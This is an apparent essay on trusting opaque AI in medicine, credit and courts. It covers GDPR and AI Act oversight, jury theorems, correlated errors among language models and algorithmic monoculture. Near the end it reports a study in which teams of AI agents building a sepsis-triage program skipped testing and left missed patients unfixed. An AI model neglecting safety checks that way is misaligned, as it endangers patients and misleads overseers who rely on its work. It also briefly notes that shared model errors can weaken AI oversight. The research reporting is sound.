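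Zakharova goes further and argues that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge because of their role in collective research, however opaque they are. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also denies that trust in AI-based science requires full transparency.

AlphaFold's testers could check its predictions against protein shapes that laboratories had determined independently. The hospital that tried out the bone-age tool could compare its results only with the opinions of its own radiologists. Ortmann's reply is therefore most convincing for models whose predictions a later test can confirm or refute, such as a biopsy for suspected cancer.

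Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who relies on an opaque system may not know the diagnosis, even if the system is very accurate. From the doctor's point of view, the diagnosis could easily be false, and a belief that could easily be false does not count as knowledge. Doctors often have to act without knowledge in this sense, such as when they call a woman back for more tests even though she probably does not have cancer. The argument gives doctors a better reason to be careful about what they tell patients than to refuse to use the system.

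Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau that defenders of the comparison need not show that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, so a model might combine features of each. The narrower claim about authority and trust is much easier to defend than the claim that AI is an expert. But patients want more than authority from a doctor, including accountability for mistakes.

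### How to choose a model

Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence for choosing between human experts, and a hospital could try to use them to choose a breast-screening system such as Vara's. One of the five, track records, works better for models than for people. A hospital can test a system on thousands of old scans, and another hospital can repeat the test on the same scans. Radiologists would need months to do this. Patients cannot run such tests themselves, so, like Ortmann's biologists, they depend on the testers.

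A model's credentials are also useful, though they are narrower than a doctor's. Vara's CE mark shows that its software has met EU requirements for a particular use. A medical licence covers far more kinds of work, partly because a doctor who is good at one task is usually competent at related ones. A regulator can withdraw either credential, but the software's certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

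Ross suggests building several opaque models with different designs and training data and checking whether they agree. Agreement is evidence for an answer if the models reach it independently, but a hospital may find it hard to learn from competing suppliers how different their training data are.

A screening system has no career interests that could bias it, as an expert might, but the company that makes it profits from selling it. Some of the researchers behind the German study work for one such company, Vara. Bell treats wrongly leaving some groups out of a model's training data as the equivalent of bias in an expert. Hospitals can ask about the funding and the training data, and can test for missing groups by measuring the model's accuracy separately for different kinds of patient.

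Arguments are the least useful. The screening system points to a region of the breast without offering an argument. A language model can produce a fluent one, but Lack and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Predicting without explaining*, from France's data protection authority (CNIL), notes that a misleading justification might even lead a doctor who cannot see the image to reject a correct answer.

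### Explaining, justifying and taking the blame

People who want accountability for a model's decisions may want someone to explain how the model turned its inputs into an output. They may instead want someone to justify the decision by giving the person affected good reasons for it. Or they may want someone to take the blame if the decision was wrong and somebody should have known better. An institution can provide one of these without the others.

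The algorithm that chose American patients for extra care by predicting their costs was easy to explain in outline, but that explanation does not justify turning away a very sick patient whose costs were low. A radiologist can justify recalling a woman for more tests without knowing how the network behind an alert works. Enough such alerts lead to a cancer diagnosis to make a recall worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test. The woman can challenge this justification, for example by pointing out that a biopsy of the same spot was clear a month ago.

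Neither an explanation nor a justification settles who should take the blame. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that machines can answer for neither their actions nor the value of their outputs. They conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if people accept responsibility for that output. This is too strong as a claim about belief. If a working smoke alarm goes off in an abandoned building, anyone inside has a good reason to believe there is a fire, even if nobody is responsible for the alarm. Their conclusion is more plausible as a rule for hospitals and courts, because people harmed by a decision have little recourse if everyone involved can blame the model.

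### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or if the person explicitly consents. When organisations rely on a contract or on consent, they must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, so a clinic that let software clear mammograms alone would probably need either the woman's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

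An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having an employee sign off on the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when the German credit agency Schufa calculates a person's credit score, the scoring is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it to decide on a loan.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. In 2025, the same court heard the case of an Austrian woman refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result would be acceptable. Such an explanation helps someone contest a decision, and an organisation can often produce one for an opaque model by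 changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that assess people's credit or assist judges. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

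The act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own EU safety rules. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Oversight that people cannot provide

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green adds that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight gives institutions an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms.

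The heart-sound trial supports the first criticism, since its participants were free to disregard the system but few noticed that it was failing. The trained physicians in Pakistan showed that being aware of automation bias does not ensure that people can resist it. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly covers how makers should design systems, and some designs do help people catch errors, but it does not require anyone to measure whether the overseers improve the decisions. Green would require institutions to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

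Ineffective oversight can also leave the human overseer with the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, because they shield the system's maker and the institution from blame much as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash. A radiologist who has a few seconds for each scan and the final say over every one could easily end up in this role.

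Under new EU product liability rules, patients injured by defective software put on the market after 9 December 2026 will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. Courts can in some cases presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. But one wrong diagnosis does not by itself make a model defective, just as it does not make a doctor negligent, so some patients harmed by a model that is right 95% of the time will have no claim against anyone.

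### If the likeness holds only for reliability

Bell adapts a test from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse for comparing experts and models. A conclusion about experts also applies to models if models share the features that make it true of experts, and no known difference stops those features from making it true of models.

The track-record argument for deference passes this test, at least for the kinds of cases where someone has compared the model with the experts. A doctor can therefore have good reason to adopt a model's probability estimate without deciding whether the model understands medicine or deserves trust in Koskinen's sense.

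Deferring to a model is harder to justify when the decision involves values. A patient who lets a cardiologist decide whether to operate usually also relies on the cardiologist to care about the result and weigh the risks roughly as the patient would. A model's accuracy alone gives no reason to expect this of it, and Ross agrees that people must continue to make these value judgements.

A model cannot deserve blame for its errors, because it cannot choose to take more care or answer for what it did, as a cardiologist can. When a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist, the cardiologist takes on part of the responsibility. When the doctor consults a model instead, nobody takes on that part unless the hospital has arranged in advance for someone to do so. If doctors face blame for following a model's bad advice but not for ignoring its good advice, they will have a reason to override it too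 often.

A hospital could instead accept responsibility for choosing the model, deciding when it should raise an alert and checking that it still works. The maker would answer for the accuracy it advertised. The doctor would answer for giving the model the right facts and for acting on anything important the model could not take into account, such as the professor's broken leg. A doctor who did both and followed the model's advice would not be to blame if the advice was wrong, even if the patient died.

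## Why several judges can be safer than the best one

Suppose a hospital has a model that is right in 88% of cases and three doctors who are each right in 80%. It could let the model decide, or it could ask all three doctors and go with the majority. If the doctors' errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model.

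This works only if the doctors make their mistakes on different cases. Suppose that with probability ρ all three give the same verdict, as if they shared a single draw, and that otherwise they judge independently. When they share a draw, the majority is no better than one doctor, so its overall accuracy is

0.8 × ρ + 0.896 × (1 − ρ) = 0.896 − 0.096ρ.

In this example ρ is also the correlation between any two doctors' errors. The model does better once ρ exceeds one sixth, so even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes cancels the advantage of asking three doctors.

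### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote, like a jury deciding between guilty and innocent. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then larger groups (of odd size) are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

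In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the claim that huge groups are infallible because it rests on unjustified premises. They see a tension between assuming that voters are competent and that they are independent. Doctors, for instance, are competent largely because they studied the same medicine and see the same scan, so a gap in the textbooks or a misleading scan will lead many of them to the same mistake. In the example with the shared draw, adding doctors raises the majority's accuracy towards 1 − 0.2ρ but never beyond it. If ρ is one half, the majority of a thousand doctors cannot be more than 90% accurate.

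### Crowds that estimate a number

When judges estimate a quantity and the group takes the average, a simple identity links the group's error to its members' errors:

(group's error)² = average squared error of the members − diversity.

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. Suppose three doctors predict that a patient will stay in hospital for 10, 15 and 23 days, and the patient leaves after 15. The group's average is 16, so its squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 25, 0 and 64, which average 29.7, and the diversity is 28.7.

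The identity holds whether or not the errors are independent, so the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. The group can still do worse than its best member, as it did here. Diversity doesn't help if it comes from bad estimates. If a fourth person guessed 60 days, the diversity would rise, but the group's average would be 27 days and its squared error 144.

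### Whether diversity trumps ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem solvers look for the highest number in a large circle of numbers. Each has a different rule for where to look next, and when one gets stuck, another takes over. Teams picked at random tended to beat teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers used similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect.

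In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed". The theorem assumes that wherever one searcher gets stuck, someone else can find an improvement, so a large enough random team will always reach the highest number. The team of top performers is in effect made up of copies of the single best searcher, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. On this reading, the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, defends the theorem's validity but accepts that her discussion of the role of randomness is valuable.

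Hong and Page's theorem may have little bearing on hospitals, even if it is valid. In their model, all the searchers recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, whereas doctors who disagree about a scan cannot tell who is right. In both settings, though, a second copy of the best judge adds nothing.

### How often language models share mistakes

A panel of language models costs far less than a panel of doctors, but it helps only if the models are wrong on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models for shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even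 those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses as a result. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, well above the one sixth at which the three doctors lost their advantage. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

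effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes, and adding similar models could never bring the total above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

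Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people were divided. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Kohli also estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent votes. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake that most of them made would count as the right answer.

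In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects shared uncertainty instead of shared mistakes. Spiro also found that the models' biases across five topics closely matched those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned them from people. Five topics are too few to be sure, but if Spiro is right, adding a person to a panel of models will correct less of the models' bias than one might hope.

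### What correlations between pairs leave out

Two panels can look identical when researchers compare their members in pairs and still perform very differently. In both panels below, each judge is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and any two judges on the same panel are both wrong in 10 of those 100.

| Per 100 cases | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
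| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three right | 60 | 70 |
| Majority right | 90 | 70 |

Panel A's majority vote is more accurate than any of its members, while Panel B's is less accurate than any of its members. But someone who always knew which member to believe would get every case right with Panel B and only 90 right with Panel A.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies the cases in which every model in a group is wrong, because no method that picks one of the models' answers can get those right. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. No vote among these models could therefore have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.3% of the problems.

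Such a limit is also hard to approach. In another of Chen's tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and choosing a model that answered correctly whenever one did would have raised this to 96.7%. Programs trained to choose a model for each question closed almost none of this gap. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it picked the same strong model every time.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

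So far the judges have all been deciding the same case. A different problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm to decide different cases, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make a group of employers worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than the judgement it replaces.

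In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, so the second firm to choose gets its second choice. If each uses its own evaluator instead, the second firm chooses based on a separate assessment of the candidates.

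For example, suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. Evaluators and the algorithm both rank the candidates with some error. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for an evaluator and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, and an evaluator does so 57% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

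| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 each would get if neither did. Neither firm can fix this alone, because a firm that went back to its own evaluator would get 122.9.

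The loss in this example is only about half a per cent, and a much better algorithm would have left both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in such a market.

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) used simulations with 1,000 candidates to compare firms that shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, firms that each had their own, and firms that all used the average of those separate estimates. The firms that used the average hired the best people, even though they all had the same ranking. The independent estimates were therefore valuable because they contained more information. Hedden and Raghavan admit that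 collecting and combining so many estimates may not be practical.

### One error repeated thousands of times

Critics of monoculture also worry about people whom every institution rejects. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. That is a good reply for hiring, but courts have no fixed number of defendants to release, and hospitals have no fixed number of cancers to find. So if they all use a model that misjudges a certain kind of person, nobody else benefits from the mistake.

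Suppose 100 hospitals each see 50 patients a year with an unusual form of a disease, and each model has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise it. If the hospitals use 100 independently built models, about ten of the models will have this fault and about 500 patients will go undiagnosed. The chance of more than 1,000 missed diagnoses is below one in 1,000. If every hospital uses the same model, the average is still 500, but there is a 90% chance that no diagnoses are missed and a 10% chance that all 5,000 patients go undiagnosed.

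A shared fault is also harder to notice. When hospitals use different models, a patient whom one hospital sends home may get the right diagnosis at another, and someone may ask why the two differed. A second opinion from a hospital that uses the same model can repeat the first. However, once someone finds a fault in a shared model, the supplier can correct it everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm's ranking determines all the results.

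### Fallibility and local knowledge

John Stuart Mill gave another reason to keep several judges. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who silence an opinion assume that they are infallible. The opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. Mill thought that a person could rely on a judgement only after exposing it to objections. A hospital that follows one model and hears no rival verdicts has few chances to find out that the model is wrong. But Mill was defending the freedom to disagree, which does not require giving every dissenter a vote. A hospital could let a model's decisions stand and still ask its doctors to record and investigate their disagreements with it.

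In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle this week. Central planners cannot get it from statistics, because statistics group together cases that people on the spot know are different. A doctor's private information about a patient is often knowledge of this sort. Hayek relied on prices to let people act on what they know and pass its effects on to others. Courts and hospitals have no equivalent, so they need another way to bring local knowledge into decisions. His argument loses some force as models gain access to more of the patient's record.

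*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes what can happen when a central scheme ignores such knowledge. It begins with German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first trees grew well, partly because they lived off the soil that the old forest had built up, but the next generation did much worse. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill acquired by working in one place, and argues that planners destroy it because they cannot see it. A model's early results might be misleading in the same way if they depend on doctors who learned their skills before it was introduced. But Scott deliberately chose schemes that failed, so the book does not show how often central schemes fail.

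### Disagreements that no expert can settle

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of the options is correct. Competent, independent voters will tend to find it, but this reasoning doesn't apply to how many innocent people a court should detain to prevent one violent crime. A vote by three judges on that question shows only which view is more common among them, and an accurate model can't settle it either.

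The case for involving several people in such a choice is that they will have to live with the result and none of them is an authority on what the others should value. But if each judge applied their own values, a defendant's liberty would depend on who was on duty. A legislature can instead debate the trade-off once and set a rule for every court, as Kentucky's did for bail. In medicine, patients can often choose for themselves, because one woman's decision to accept more false alarms for earlier detection need not bind anyone else.

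### The case for relying on the best judge

Adding weaker judges to a strong one can make decisions worse. Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time votes with two doctors who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when the model and at least one doctor are right, or when only the doctors are:

0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.889.

Giving the doctors equal votes lowers accuracy from 95% to 89%. The best rule here is to follow the model every time, although the doctors' disagreement is a reason to be less confident in its answer.

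The same dilution occurs in real panels. On one of Kohli's other sets of questions, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. The panel on the first set had nine members, and removing any one of six of them made it more accurate. Giving more accurate members more weight barely helped. But a hospital needs past cases with known answers to find out which judge is best, and judges' accuracy can differ widely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found accuracies ranging from 57.7% to 90.5%. Without past cases, a panel is safer than one judge picked at random.

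Panels also take time. A conference of radiologists can meet several days after a mammogram, but a doctor who suspects sepsis has to act within hours, and the officer at the overpass had less than a minute. Even when there is time, every extra reading takes time that a specialist could use to see another patient.

A group may also take less care than one person would. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

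Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, on another task, which was to recommend news articles without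 spreading misinformation.

In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they knew about it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

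The agents in the experiment divided up a job, whereas the members of a diagnostic panel all judge the same case, so the experiment does not show that panels are less safe than single judges. It still suggests that a hospital with two readers should make one person responsible for the final decision, since each reader may otherwise assume the other will catch what they miss.

### Comparing ways to combine judges

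The table compares five arrangements for making 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Each model is right 90% of the time and each doctor 80%. Their errors are independent, except that the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The last column counts errors that no disagreement or appeal reveals.

| Arrangement | Readings by doctors | Right decisions | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0 | 900 | 100 |
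| Two doctors, with a third if they disagree | 2,320 | 896 | 40 |
| A model and a doctor, with a second doctor if they disagree | 1,260 | 928 | 20 |
| Two models, with a doctor if they disagree | 126 | 938 | 37 |
| One model, with a doctor hearing appeals | 85 | 923 | 60 |

The appeals row assumes that the model refuses half the applicants, wrongly refusing 50 and wrongly accepting 50. It also assumes that 80% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 10% of those rightly refused.

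### Blind second opinions

The table's results for two or three judges hold only if each judge decides before learning what the others think. A second doctor who sees the first verdict may adopt it, and the hospital would then pay for a second opinion that adds little. Lange points to a 2021 proposal by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel to get a second opinion from another human expert when a doctor and an AI system disagree. In the table, this would send 260 cases to a second doctor and raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. If the second doctor knew that the model had the better record and always sided with it, accuracy would fall back to 90%.

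Hospitals also have to decide what to do when readers disagree. Suppose two readers each find 70% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. If either reader can recall a woman, together they find 91% of cancers but raise false alarms for nearly 10% of healthy women. If both have to agree, they raise almost no false alarms but find only 49% of cancers. The German screening program avoids this choice by sending disputed scans to a conference, which takes more of the radiologists' time.

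### Models from different sources

Doctors have far fewer cases to read if they review only those on which two models disagree. When two equally good models disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so settling disagreements by coin toss would leave accuracy at 90%, the same as either model alone. A doctor therefore only has to beat a coin toss on the disputed cases to improve the result. That is easier than it looks in the table but harder than on ordinary cases, because the cases good models disagree on are often difficult for people too.

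The danger is that both models will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

*p* × *q* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

Using models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, should lower ρ, the correlation between their errors. In one test it fell from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, that drop reduces the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce that share to 6.8%. In the test itself, shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they rose slightly under another method of reading the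 models' judgements. Kohli likewise found that the three most similar pairs of models came from different companies.

A hospital should therefore choose a second model by testing both models on the hospital's past cases and counting how often both are wrong on the same case. Different suppliers are still worth trying, since Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from a single model of the same quality. Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared mistake. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

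Adding a doctor to a model may help more than adding a second model. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, by Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, lists reasons to expect people and models to make different mistakes. A doctor can see the patient, has experience from outside medicine and thinks in terms of causes, while a model has learned from far more cases and detects small numerical differences. These reasons are weaker when both see only the same image, or when the model learned from doctors' labels.

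### Human review only on appeal

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model decide first and that people review only the decisions someone appeals, much as higher courts do. Reviewers can then spend their time on a few cases and consider facts the model never had, such as a patient's unusual circumstances. The paper's examples include fertility care and the allocation of organs for transplant.

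The proposal depends on people with good cases being more likely to appeal than others. In the table, the doctor hears 85 appeals, corrects 32 wrong refusals and overturns 9 correct ones. If half the people the model refused appealed, whether or not they had a good case, the doctor would hear 250 appeals, correct 20 wrong refusals and overturn 45 correct ones. Accuracy would fall to 87.5%, below that of the model alone. Appeals are also less useful if people with good cases lack the time, money or confidence to make them.

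People don't appeal mistakes that seem to be in their favour. A patient who is refused a kidney will know about the refusal, but a woman whose cancer the software missed will be relieved to hear that her mammogram is clear. Jailed defendants can challenge their detention, but when a court wrongly releases someone, that person's future victims have no way to appeal. An institution that relies on appeals to catch mistakes therefore also has to review a random sample of uncontested decisions.
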